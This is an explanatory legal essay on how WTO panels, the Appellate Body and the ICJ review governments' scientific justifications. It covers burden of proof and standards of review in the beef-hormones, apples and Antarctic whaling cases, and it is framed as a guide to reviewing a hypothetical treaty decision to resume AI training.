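# How international tribunals review scientific justification: WTO food-safety disputes, the ICJ whaling case and decisions to resume AI training

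## The two treaties, their tribunals and the main disputes

Governments sometimes ask an international tribunal to decide whether another government's decision has adequate scientific support. The tribunal's members are lawyers or diplomats. They may have to consider whether a hormone in beef causes cancer, or how many whales a study needs, and the scientists who give evidence often disagree. The members are not trained to settle such questions themselves, and the treaty has probably given that job to someone else. But if they accept whatever the government's own scientists concluded, the treaty's requirement for scientific support has little force, since a government can usually find some expert who supports its decision.

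Disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a 2014 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, deal with this problem at length. WTO members have litigated over food-safety and quarantine rules since the 1990s, beginning with a dispute about beef from hormone-treated cattle. The ICJ examined Japan's killing of Antarctic whales for research. A WTO member needs a scientific justification to restrict trade, while a party to the whaling convention needs one to be exempt from a restriction on whaling.

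### The SPS Agreement

Every country restricts some imports to keep its food safe and prevent the spread of pests and diseases. Such rules can also shelter domestic farmers from competition. In an introduction reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the WTO's secretariat explains that a health rule that health does not require is a very effective barrier to trade, and that its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge. The older trade rules, in force since 1948, already let governments take measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they did not discriminate unjustifiably. As negotiators lowered other barriers in the trade round that created the WTO, governments feared that health rules would take their place. They responded with the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement,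 which took effect with the WTO itself on 1 January 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health and "phytosanitary" to plant health. An SPS measure is a trade rule meant to protect either from food-borne risks, pests or diseases, such as a ban, quarantine, inspection, test requirement or residue limit.

Article 2.2 contains the basic duty. Members may apply an SPS measure only to the extent necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". The one exception is for provisional measures under Article 5.7.

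Article 5.1 makes the duty more concrete by requiring members to base their measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, assessors must take into account the available scientific evidence, production methods, inspection and testing methods, the prevalence of particular pests or diseases, ecological conditions and quarantine treatment.

Annex A defines risk assessment in two ways, depending on the danger. For a pest or disease, assessors must evaluate the likelihood that it will enter the country, establish itself or spread "according to" the measures the government might apply, along with the biological and economic damage that could follow. For additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, they need only evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on health. A quarantine rule therefore requires a more demanding assessment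 than a food rule, because assessors have to estimate a likelihood and consider how different measures would change it.

The agreement lets each government choose how much safety to seek. It calls the chosen level the "appropriate level of protection", though a note in Annex A says many members call it the "acceptable level of risk". Norway gave an example during the beef dispute, recorded in the WTO's appeal report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). One country may choose to tolerate almost no deaths from a substance, while another may choose to accept one death per million people each year. Tribunals mainly review the measure each country picks to reach its level.

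That freedom has limits. International bodies publish standards for many of these risks, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission does so for food. A measure that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. Article 3.3 lets a member aim for more protection than the standard would give, either where "there is a scientific justification" or as a consequence of a level of protection the member has set in accordance with Article 5. The appeal judges in the beef dispute said the article was not clearly drafted. They read it as giving members a right of their own, rather than an exception to a duty to follow international standards, but held that a member using the right still needs a risk assessment. Article 5.5 also bars a member from setting arbitrarily different levels of protection in different situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on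 trade.

Under Article 5.6, an SPS measure may not restrict trade more than the member's chosen level of protection requires. A footnote specifies that a measure breaches this rule only if an alternative is reasonably available, given technical and economic feasibility, achieves that level of protection, and restricts trade significantly less. An alternative that falls slightly short of that level does not count, even if it is cheaper for exporters.

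Under Article 5.7, a member may adopt a provisional measure when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient. It must base the measure on the "available pertinent information", which can include the findings of international organisations and the measures other countries apply. It must also seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

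### Panels and the Appellate Body

A government that objects to an SPS measure first consults the government that imposed it. If the talks fail, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, sets up a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case. The panel is the first-instance tribunal and the only one that finds facts. The WTO's dispute settlement rules require it to make an "objective assessment" of the matter, including the facts. Under the SPS Agreement, the panel should also take advice from experts, chosen in consultation with the parties, when a dispute involves scientific or technical issues.

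Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020. Three of its members heard each appeal, and they could review only questions of law and legal interpretation. In the beef dispute, they explained that the panel decides questions of fact, such as whether the Codex Commission has adopted a standard for a particular hormone and how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Whether the facts amount to a breach of the treaty is a question of law, and so is whether the panel assessed them objectively. A losing government could therefore bring the scientific record before the appeal judges by arguing that the panel had not been objective. The European side tried this in its 1997 appeal, accusing the panel of distorting the views of its own experts. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel had sometimes misinterpreted the evidence, but found that it had still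 met its duty to assess the facts objectively.

The Appellate Body could rule only on questions of law and could not send a dispute back to the panel for more fact-finding, which affected several later cases. If it overturned the panel's legal reasoning and the panel had not found the facts that the correct reasoning required, the question stayed open. It declined to examine the beef ban under Article 5.6 partly because it could not assume that the panel had made all the necessary findings. Neither a panel nor the Appellate Body can strike down a national law. When they find a breach, they recommend that the government bring its measure into conformity with the agreement.

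### The hormones dispute

Farmers in some countries give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The dispute concerned six of these hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. The European Communities, as the European Union then called itself in WTO proceedings, began to restrict them in 1981 with a directive that banned hormonal substances in farm animals. The directive let member states keep allowing all of the six except MGA for growth promotion until the Community had studied them further. In 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted a directive that banned the other five as growth promoters as well. The European Court of Justice annulled the 1985 directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the Council adopted a substantively identical one two weeks later. A 1996 directive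 kept the ban in place.

The ban applied equally to European farmers and importers. It allowed some medical and breeding uses under certain conditions, but barred meat from any animal that had received any of the six hormones to promote growth. This affected the United States and Canada, where farmers had long used these hormones. Both countries complained to the WTO in 1996, and the same three panelists heard the two cases.

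In August 1997 the panel found three breaches. The ban did not follow the international standards for five of the hormones, and the European Communities had not justified the departure. The ban was not based on a risk assessment. The Communities had also set inconsistent levels of protection, because they allowed no residue of the growth hormones in beef but set no limit on residues of carbadox and olaquindox, two drugs that promote growth in pigs. The panel suspected a protectionist motive, pointing out that Europe had a surplus of beef and that, before the ban, a far smaller share of cattle had received the hormones in Europe than in North America.

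The WTO's Appellate Body reported in January 1998 and upheld only one of the three findings. It declined to infer that the ban was meant to keep out American and Canadian beef. The record showed deep public anxiety about studies linking hormones to cancer and about scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. It also showed a practical need to harmonise the rules of member states, four or five of which had allowed some of the hormones while the rest banned them. But the European Communities lost under Article 5.1 because they had not produced a risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban. Sincere concern for health therefore did not excuse the lack of scientific support, which is why the later disputes depend so heavily on what a risk assessment contains.

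### The whaling convention and its research exception

The whaling treaty is half a century older. Its preamble sets out two aims, conserving whale stocks and making possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry" (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). Most of the rules about catching whales are in an attached Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend. Each party has one vote on the Commission. An amendment needs three-quarters of the votes cast and must be based on "scientific findings". A party that objects in time is not bound by the amendment until it withdraws the objection.

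In 1982 the Commission used this power to adopt a moratorium, which set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season near the coast. The Commission was to keep the limit under review, based on the best scientific advice, and carry out a comprehensive assessment by 1990. Two other parts of the Schedule matter for the Japanese case. One bars factory ships, on which crews process whales at sea, from taking any of the larger whales except minke whales. The other bans commercial whaling in a Southern Ocean sanctuary.

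Article VIII allows an exception to all three. A government may grant its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling that accords with the article is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report each permit to the Commission at once. The article also requires whalers to process the animals as far as practicable, and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. A research programme can therefore lawfully sell whale meat, which is one reason critics suspected that research was not the real purpose.

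The Commission's Scientific Committee, set up in 1950, consists mostly of scientists nominated by governments. Since 1979, governments have had to submit proposed permits to the Committee before issuing them. Each proposal must state the aims of the research, the number, sex, size and stock of the animals, the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part and the possible effect on conservation. The Committee reviews and comments on the proposal but cannot refuse the permit. When its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view as its own, as the International Court of Justice noted in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Before that case, no court had tested the limits of a government's wide discretion to issue permits.

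### JARPA and JARPA II

Japan objected to the moratorium in time but withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia said it did so under the threat of American trade sanctions. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan used Article VIII to launch the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA).

Australia and Japan explained the timing differently. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It argued that the Commission had justified the moratorium by the lack of good data on whale stocks, so it made sense to start collecting data as soon as possible.

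JARPA ran for 18 seasons, until 2004–05. Japan first proposed to kill 825 Antarctic minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke figure to 300, before raising it to 400, plus or minus 10 per cent, from 1995–96. Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in all under the programme.

JARPA II followed without a break in November 2005 and roughly doubled the numbers. Its target sample sizes, meaning the number of whales that the plan proposed to kill each year, were:

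- 850 minke whales, plus or minus 10 per cent
- 50 fin whales
- 50 humpback whales

The plan's four stated objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the method for managing minke whales. The second objective drew on the krill surplus hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, earlier whalers killed so many large whales that more krill was left for the smaller minke whales, whose numbers grew, and the recovering large species now compete with minke whales for the same food. Japan said it aimed only to build an ecosystem model that could take account of the hypothesis among other ideas, not to verify it. The emphasis on several species was still Japan's main reason for adding fin and humpback whales and for killing more minke whales than before.

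The research ships followed preset routes. When the crew met a lone whale of a target species within three nautical miles of the route, they killed it, and when they met a group, they killed two at random. The plan also included non-lethal methods, such as sighting surveys, satellite tags and small tissue samples. Japan argued that its first two objectives needed data from internal organs and stomach contents, which researchers can get only from dead animals. The programme had no end date, although Japan planned to review it every six years.

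Scientists on the Committee disagreed about the JARPA II plan before the programme began. Japan submitted the plan in March 2005, more than a year before the Committee held its final review of the earlier programme, JARPA. In protest, 63 participants declined to join the review of JARPA II until the Committee had finished reviewing JARPA, and they submitted separate criticisms of the new plan. Japan issued the permits anyway, as the review procedure allowed.

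Australia sued Japan on 31 May 2010, and New Zealand intervened without becoming a party. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Australia and Japan had each done so in a general declaration, and the judges unanimously rejected Japan's argument that the maritime-boundary reservation in Australia's declaration excluded the case. Unlike the Appellate Body, the Court decides questions of fact as well as law, and neither side can appeal its judgment. Sixteen judges sat, including one whom Australia appointed because the bench had no Australian.

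On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", because the programme's design and implementation were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges treated all whaling other than research and subsistence whaling by indigenous peoples as forbidden by the Schedule, so they did not need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and to grant no more under the programme. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the Scientific Committee, but this did not make the permits lawful.

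### The disputes in outline

The table lists the cases by date. For WTO disputes, the year is that of the Appellate Body's report, except for EC–Biotech, which ended with the panel's report and is listed by that report's year. For the whaling case, it is the year of the ICJ's judgment.

| Dispute | Measure | Science at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC–Hormones (1998) | European ban on meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones | Whether hormone residues in meat could cause cancer | Breach: no risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban |
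| Australia–Salmon (1998) | Australian ban on uncooked Canadian salmon | Whether dead salmon could bring fish diseases into Australia | Breach: no proper risk assessment, and laxer treatment of other fish imports |
| Japan–Agricultural Products II (1999) | Japanese demand for separate quarantine tests on each variety of a fruit | Whether treatment against the codling moth works differently on different varieties | Breach: insufficient scientific evidence |
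| Japan–Apples (2003) | Japanese orchard inspections, buffer zones and other conditions for American apples | Whether mature, healthy-looking apples can spread fire blight, a bacterial disease | Breach: insufficient scientific evidence |
| EC–Biotech (2006) | European freeze on approvals of genetically modified products, and bans by six member states | Whether doubts about health and environmental effects justified the delay and the bans | Breach: undue delay, and national bans without an adequate risk assessment |
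| US/Canada–Continued Suspension (2008) | American and Canadian trade sanctions, which continued after Europe revised its hormone ban | Whether newer European studies supported the revised ban | No ruling on the revised ban: the Appellate Body reversed the panel and could not complete the analysis |
| Australia–Apples (2010) | Australian conditions for New Zealand apples | How likely the apples were to bring in fire blight, another plant disease and an insect pest | Breach: flawed risk assessment; no final answer under Article 5.6 |
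| Whaling in the Antarctic (2014) | Japanese special permits for JARPA II | Whether the research aims justified the number of whales killed | Permits fell outside Article VIII; Japan had to revoke them |
| Korea–Radionuclides (2019) | Korean import bans and extra tests on Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident | Whether less restrictive testing would keep consumers' exposure to radiation low enough | Korea largely won: the Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings |

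In six of the eight trade disputes, the government that had restricted imports lost at least partly on the science. That figure is a poor guide to how a tribunal would treat an ordinary health measure, because governments tend to challenge the weak ones.

If a treaty halted AI training and had an expert body decide when it could resume, a state that disputed the decision might ask a tribunal whether the science supported it. No treaty yet provides for such a decision, so the WTO food-safety cases and the ICJ whaling case are the closest available guide to how a tribunal would review one.

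## Who must prove what, and how closely the tribunal looks

Before a tribunal examines any science, it has to settle which side carries the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. It also has to choose a standard of review, meaning how closely it will examine a decision that someone else had the authority to make. The burden of proof can decide a case, since a government with weak evidence may win if its opponent has to prove it wrong. So can the standard of review, because a tribunal that answers the scientific question for itself may rule against a government that had respectable evidence. The WTO and the ICJ placed the burden differently. Their standards of review share some wording, but they applied it to different things.

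### The burden of proof at the WTO

The panel in the hormones dispute began with the ordinary rule that a complainant must make its case first, but held that in SPS disputes the government imposing a measure carries the "evidentiary burden". It relied partly on the words "Members shall ensure that", which introduce many of the agreement's duties. It also cited Article 5.8, which entitles a government to an explanation of a foreign measure that restricts its exports and does not follow an international standard. Finally, it reasoned that because Article 3.2 presumes that a measure conforming to an international standard is lawful, a government whose measure does not conform must prove that its measure is lawful.

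The WTO's Appellate Body rejected all of these arguments. It saw no logical connection between a duty to ensure something and who must prove a breach of that duty. A government that asks for reasons under Article 5.8 is probably still deciding whether to bring a case, and the answer may help it bring one. The presumption in Article 3.2 may encourage governments to adopt international standards, but it does not justify a special burden of proof on those that choose otherwise, which would often amount to a penalty.

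The panel had also treated Article 3.3 as an exception to a duty to follow international standards. Under the older trade rules, a government that relies on an exception has to justify itself. The Appellate Body read Article 3.3 as a right, and said that calling a provision an exception does not by itself shift the burden of proof. The United States and Canada therefore had to establish a prima facie case under each article they invoked, even though the European ban was stricter than the Codex standards. A prima facie case has enough evidence and argument to oblige the panel to rule for the complaining party if the other side does not effectively answer it.

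To make a case under Article 5.1, a complainant has to show that the government lacks a risk assessment that supports its measure. It does not have to prove that the food is safe, and it can use Article 5.8 beforehand to find out what the government is relying on. The European Communities won the argument about the burden of proof but still lost under Article 5.1. The United States and Canada said they had assessed the risks of the hormone MGA before approving it, and the European Communities complained that the two countries refused to hand over their studies, which they said were confidential. The panel still found that the two countries had made a prima facie case on MGA, and the Appellate Body upheld the Article 5.1 finding for all six hormones.

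The burden of proof can still decide individual points. In the apples dispute, New Zealand challenged Australia's estimates of how likely fire blight was to arrive at each of eight steps in the import process. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report on the appeal, *Australia* (2010), the panel found that New Zealand had not made a prima facie case on two of the steps. Australia therefore did not have to defend those two estimates, although it lost on the assessment as a whole.

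The burden of proof works differently for a government that has already lost once. The European Communities revised their hormone ban in 2003 and brought their own case when the United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions. They were now the complainant, but their claim depended on showing that the new ban was lawful. The panel let them start from a presumption that they had complied in good faith, but then said that the United States and Canada had rebutted it and that the two sides' presumptions had "neutralized" each other.

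The WTO Appellate Body found in *United States* (2008), its report on the sanctions, that the panel had misallocated the burden of proof. It had difficulty telling from the panel's reasoning which side had to prove which allegation. It accepted that the Communities may have acted in good faith, but said this did not settle whether the new ban complied. The Communities had to describe the new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998.

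### The burden of proof in the whaling case

The International Court of Justice never announced a general rule on who must prove what under Article VIII of the whaling convention. It reasoned that a government issuing a special permit necessarily decides that the killing is for scientific research, so the Court would look to that government "to explain the objective basis for its determination". Japan therefore had to give the explanation, even though Australia was the complainant. The Court concluded that the evidence did not establish that the design of JARPA II, Japan's whaling programme, was reasonable in relation to its aims. If Australia had carried the burden, gaps in the evidence would have counted against Australia instead.

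Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought Australia should have carried the burden of proof (Owada, 2014, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*). He reasoned that because Article VIII gives governments the power to issue permits, the Court should have presumed that Japan had used this power in good faith and after careful thought, unless Australia proved otherwise. He cited the Court's 2009 judgment on navigation rights on the San Juan River, in which the Court required Costa Rica to prove with "concrete and specific facts" that Nicaragua's rules for the river were unreasonable. Judge Abraham likewise objected that the majority's reasoning rested on a presumption unfavourable to Japan (Abraham, 2014, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*).

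Legal scholars took up the point a year later on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Coelho suggested that Owada's opinion helps to explain why the judgment might not have convinced the Japanese authorities. James Harrison, replying there, conceded that the Court could be criticised for not saying why it had reversed the burden. He defended the Court by drawing on the opening words of Article VIII, "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". Australia had read the article as a limited exception to the convention's rules. If the Court agreed, it would be natural to expect Japan to show that it qualified for the exception. In reply, *Owada and the whale* (2015) called Harrison's arguments sound but speculative, since the Court had not expressly adopted Australia's reading.

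The complaint about the Court's silence seems fair. The Court said that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of Article VIII was justified, which fits poorly with the idea that it treated the article as a narrow exception. There is still a practical case for the result, because Japan had designed the programme and knew how it had chosen the number of whales, whereas Australia could only point to what the published plan left out. A presumption of good faith does not supply the missing explanation, because a government can honestly believe its programme is sound and still be unable to show why.

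The two systems are also closer in practice than in their rules. Once a WTO complainant identifies a gap in a risk assessment and backs it with evidence, the regulating government has to answer. The difference in rules matters most when the complainant misses the gap or cannot get the documents that would reveal it.

### Europe's argument for deference

In the hormones appeal, the European Communities also argued that the panel had looked too closely. They said it should have given weight to the regulator's own judgment (deference) on three matters: the decision to seek more protection than the Codex standards offered, the scientific assessment and management of the risk, and the refusal to accept any added risk of cancer.

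The Communities described two ways a panel could review such decisions. Under de novo review, the panel could reach its own view and would check whether the national authority had reached the right answer. Under deference, it would not redo the authority's investigation and would check only whether the authority had followed the procedure that WTO rules require.

The Communities relied on Article 17.6(i) of another WTO treaty, the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which governs extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Under that article, a panel must check whether the national authorities established the facts properly and evaluated them in an unbiased and objective way. If they did, the panel must accept their evaluation even if it would have reached a different conclusion. The Communities called this a "deferential reasonableness standard" and said it should apply to all highly complex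 factual questions, including health risks from toxins and contaminants.

The Appellate Body refused to apply Article 17.6, the anti-dumping treaty's standard of review, to disputes under the SPS Agreement. The SPS Agreement contains no standard of review, and nothing in it suggested that governments had meant to import one from the anti-dumping treaty. When ministers concluded the WTO agreements, they decided to consider after three years whether Article 17.6 was "capable of general application". The Appellate Body took this as evidence that ministers knew it applied only to anti-dumping cases. It added that the standard of review reflects a balance between the powers that governments gave to the WTO and those they kept, and that a panel might upset this balance by inventing its own standard.

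The judges relied on Article 11 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which requires panels to make an objective assessment of the facts. They held that this rules out de novo review, which panels are poorly equipped to carry out anyway. It also rules out total deference, because a panel that accepted whatever the national authorities found would not be assessing the facts itself. On questions of law, such as what "risk assessment" means, panels owe the government no deference and apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation.

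This formula rules out the two extremes but gives a panel little help in choosing a position between them. The objectivity requirement mainly governs the panel's own conduct and does not specify how strongly a panel must disagree with a regulator before ruling against it. One panel might objectively weigh all the expert evidence and prefer the majority view, while another might objectively find that a minority view was respectable enough for the government to rely on. Both could claim to follow Article 11 yet reach opposite results on the same ban.

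### Four checks on a risk assessment

The problem came up ten years later in the sanctions dispute. The revised European ban was permanent for oestradiol-17β, based on scientific opinions from 1999, 2000 and 2002, and provisional for the other five hormones. The panel cited Article 11, quoted the 1998 ruling correctly and acknowledged that a government may rely on minority science. The WTO Appellate Body still found that the panel had applied the wrong standard, which shows that the 1998 formula had settled little.

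The judges started from a division of labour. The government performs the risk assessment and the panel reviews it. A panel that decides whether the assessment is correct has taken over the government's task. It should decide only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment, which makes it "objectively justifiable" in that limited sense. They then set out what a panel should do:

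1. Identify the scientific basis on which the government adopted the measure. This may be a minority view.
2. Verify that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source. Other scientists need not agree with it, but it must have enough scientific and methodological rigour to count as legitimate science in its field.
3. Assess whether the reasoning built on that science is objective and coherent, so that the evidence sufficiently supports the particular conclusions the government drew.
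4. Determine whether the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

The same limits apply to the panel's outside experts. They can help with each of the four checks, but the panel may not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result.

The panel in the sanctions dispute instead began by surveying its experts' views on whether oestradiol-17β damages DNA, and accepted either the majority view or the one that seemed best argued and most specific. It reported that three experts saw no appreciable cancer risk from the residues. The Appellate Body found that the panel had "somewhat peremptorily decided what it considered to be the best science". It said that neither the panel nor its experts had the job of deciding whether there was an appreciable risk, and that they should have started with the European opinions and the studies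 cited in them. One expert had told the panel that the two sides made different assumptions about how the hormone causes harm, and that the evidence had proved neither. The Appellate Body said the panel should have considered whether this testimony showed some scientific support for the European position.

The European Communities again asked for a lenient standard in this appeal, under which any "reasonable scientific basis" would be enough. The Appellate Body recalled that it had rejected a similar request in 1998, but its new test gave the European Communities much of what they wanted on the choice between competing scientific views. The test remains strict in its third and fourth checks, because a government can cite excellent studies and still draw conclusions that those studies do not support.

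The ruling also allowed losing governments to appeal on the ground that a panel had used the wrong standard of review. The United States and Canada argued that the panel had merely used its freedom to weigh the evidence, but the Appellate Body held that using the wrong standard is an error of law.

### Reviewing the steps inside an assessment

Australia tried to extend this leniency in 2010. Its quarantine agency had assessed the risks from New Zealand apples by estimating a series of probabilities and combining them. Where the agency thought the evidence was limited or the biology too variable, it relied on its experts' judgment. Australia argued that a panel should accept these intermediate judgments if they fell within a range the scientific community could consider legitimate, and that only the final conclusion should have to pass the test of objectivity and coherence. New Zealand replied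 that this would shelter the assessment from effective review.

The WTO Appellate Body sided with New Zealand and distinguished an assessor's evidence from its reasoning. A panel checks only whether the evidence, meaning the scientific and technical studies the assessor relies on, is legitimate science, because panels are not well suited to doing science. It examines the reasoning more closely, because it can tell whether the conclusions rest on the evidence only by following the steps between them. Expert judgment about a probability counts as reasoning, even when the assessor uses it because the evidence is uncertain.

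In the Australian assessment, the agency explained its estimates at the intermediate steps but gave no separate reasoning for the overall result, so a panel that could review only the final conclusion would have had almost nothing to examine.

The judges upheld the panel's view that the agency should have documented its expert judgments and explained how it reached them, though they did not object to the use of expert judgment as such. Australia argued that Article 5.1, which calls for an assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances", allows flexibility when evidence is scarce. The judges answered that an assessor facing uncertainty must still use the evidence that exists. They added that Australia's choice to express the risk partly in numbers suggested some confidence in the data.

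Australia also argued that a flaw should matter only if it is serious enough to destroy reasonable confidence in the whole assessment. It took this threshold from a panel that reviewed Australia's revised salmon rules in 2000. The Appellate Body said the earlier panel had not meant to set a general standard. The apples panel had in any case found faults at four of the eight import steps for fire blight, and in the method for combining the steps. The ruling therefore leaves some doubt about how a panel should treat an assessment with one minor unexplained step.

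The judges also described the 2008 checks as practical guidance that a panel need not follow mechanically. The underlying requirement is a rational or objective relationship between the science, the assessment and the measure.

### The ICJ's reasonableness test

In the whaling case, Japan initially asked for a very light standard of review. It argued that the government issuing a permit is best placed to evaluate the research and has a "margin of appreciation", meaning room to make its own judgment. In Japan's view, the Court could ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary or capricious", manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Judges would protect the integrity of the process and leave the decision itself to the government. Australia wanted the Court to examine the programme's design, implementation and results. New Zealand similarly treated the issue as simply whether Japan had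 complied with the treaty.

Near the end of the hearings, Japan said it now agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the test was whether a state's decision is objectively reasonable. It defined this in the words of the 2008 WTO ruling, as a decision supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. Japan's counsel, Vaughan Lowe, suggested that the Court ask whether a state could reasonably regard the programme as scientific research. He said that judges could no more draw a line between science and non-science than they could decide what is art.

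The International Court of Justice accepted that Article VIII gives a State some discretion to refuse a permit or set its conditions. But whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The Court said it would ask first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its killing of whales, both as planned and as carried out, was "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives".

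The second part starts from the government's own aims. The Court said it would consider the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing and how the planners had chosen sample sizes. It would also compare planned with actual catches and look at the programme's time frame, scientific output and links with related research. It would not judge the scientific merit or importance of the aims, decide whether the programme was the best possible way to achieve them, or settle disagreements about whaling policy.

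The test does not depend on what officials privately wanted. The Court observed that governments often pursue several goals with one policy, so an official's wish to keep a whaling fleet in work would not by itself make a programme unlawful. But a government may not kill more whales than the research needs, whether to keep the fleet in work or to raise money for the research.

The WTO and ICJ tests both compare a government's conclusions or methods with a basis that the government itself has chosen. A WTO panel reviewing a risk assessment mainly looks at the document and the science behind it, while the ICJ also looked at how the whaling programme had worked in practice. A research plan that seemed sensible when written could therefore fail the ICJ test because of what happened later, for example if the ships caught far fewer whales than the plan said the research required.

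### The dissenting judges

Owada thought the Court had reached this test through a "jump in logic". Australia had proposed looking at the programme's design and implementation, and Japan had accepted objective reasonableness as the standard for reviewing a state's decision. In his view, the majority combined the two as if both sides had agreed to the result. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, similarly argued that Australia had called design and implementation instructive evidence of a permit's real purpose, but the Court made them the sole object of its review.

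Owada also complained that the majority had taken the WTO wording out of context. The Appellate Body had used it in 2008 to stop a panel from acting as its own risk assessor. In Owada's view, the ICJ used it for the opposite purpose and made its own scientific assessment of JARPA II. He would have used the reasonableness test to catch decisions that are arbitrary or plainly outside acceptable limits. He thought the Court could check whether Japan had followed the convention's procedures, whether it had acted in good faith and whether its programme fit the generally accepted notion of scientific research, but that anything more detailed was a matter for the Scientific Committee. On that approach, he found the programme reasonable, though far from perfect.

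Calling the majority's review de novo seems too strong. The Court accepted Japan's aims and found no basis for saying that lethal methods were unreasonable in themselves. It then asked whether the means fit those aims, which resembles the WTO's third check, on whether conclusions follow from the evidence. Still, judges must have some view of the statistics to decide whether a sample is larger than a study needs, and Owada was right that this took them into scientific questions. Coelho's Völkerrechtsblog post mentions a similar worry from Natalie Dobson, who described the Court's temptation to take on a scientific role as "a game of musical chairs".

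Yusuf objected mainly that the standard was "extraneous" to the convention. The Court had tested a decision for "objective and reasonable" grounds only once before, in a 2012 advisory opinion on an essentially administrative matter. It had discussed reasonableness in a 1989 case about an Italian factory, but only because the treaty in that case prohibited arbitrary treatment. Yusuf would have looked for the limits on Japan's discretion in Article VIII, the Schedule's rules on submitting permits and the Commission's guidelines.

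This approach might not have been more lenient, because Yusuf also thought the Court should have considered whether the moratorium and the whale sanctuary had changed the convention so much that lethal research no longer fitted its purpose. A government could fail that inquiry even with a well-designed programme. The lack of precedent also matters less than it first appears, because Article VIII uses the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" without giving a method for applying it. Any court would have had to devise one, as the WTO judges did when they derived four checks from a general duty to be objective.

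Abraham disagreed with a purely objective test. In his view, the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine the aims a government is actually pursuing. He also set a higher threshold for finding fault. He saw no manifest mismatch between the programme's stated aims and its methods, and did not consider the sample sizes manifestly excessive. Examining a government's real aims follows the treaty's wording closely, but it is difficult when ministries and officials want different things from the same programme. It also leads towards an accusation of bad faith, which Owada said a court should accept only on conclusive evidence.

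Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, stressed the discretion the convention leaves to governments. He thought the Court needed to decide whether JARPA II was commercial, and concluded that it was not. He also accused the majority of taking over the role of the convention's bodies, and Owada and Yusuf shared this objection.

Leaving the matter to those bodies is difficult because the Scientific Committee cannot refuse a permit. If the Court had declined to examine the programme's design, Japan could have disregarded the Committee's criticism, and no institution could have ruled on whether the killing was really for research. Owada answered that governments had chosen this arrangement. When they drafted the convention in 1946, one delegate proposed requiring governments to consult the Commission before issuing permits, but the conference did not adopt the idea. That history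 supports giving governments wide discretion over how to run a research programme, but it is weaker support for letting them decide conclusively that a programme counts as research, since Owada himself accepted that the Court could review that question to some extent.

### One import ban under each standard

An invented example shows when the choice of standard would change the result. Suppose a country bans fruit treated with a certain pesticide, and an exporting country challenges the ban. The importing country's food agency followed every required procedure. Its risk assessment relies on two studies in which a respected university laboratory found tumours in animals. Four of the five experts the tribunal consults think the studies are probably wrong. The agency also multiplied the estimated risk by ten to allow for children's greater sensitivity. Without that factor, the estimated risk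 would be within the level the country accepts.

The table compares three versions of these facts. In the first, the agency gave no reason for the factor of ten, and the exporting country challenges that factor. In the second, the agency supported the factor with data on how children absorb the pesticide. In the third, the agency again gave no reason, but the exporting country challenges only the animal studies. The example assumes that a treaty applies the ICJ test, and Owada's reading of it, to import bans.

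| Standard | Factor unexplained and challenged | Factor explained | Factor unexplained but not challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo review | Ban fails | Ban fails | Ban fails |
| Procedural deference, as the European Communities described it in 1997 | Ban stands | Ban stands | Ban stands |
| WTO checks after 2008 and 2010 | Ban fails | Ban stands | Ban probably stands |
| ICJ reasonableness test | Ban fails | Ban stands | Ban probably fails |
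| Owada's reading of reasonableness | Ban probably stands | Ban stands | Ban stands |

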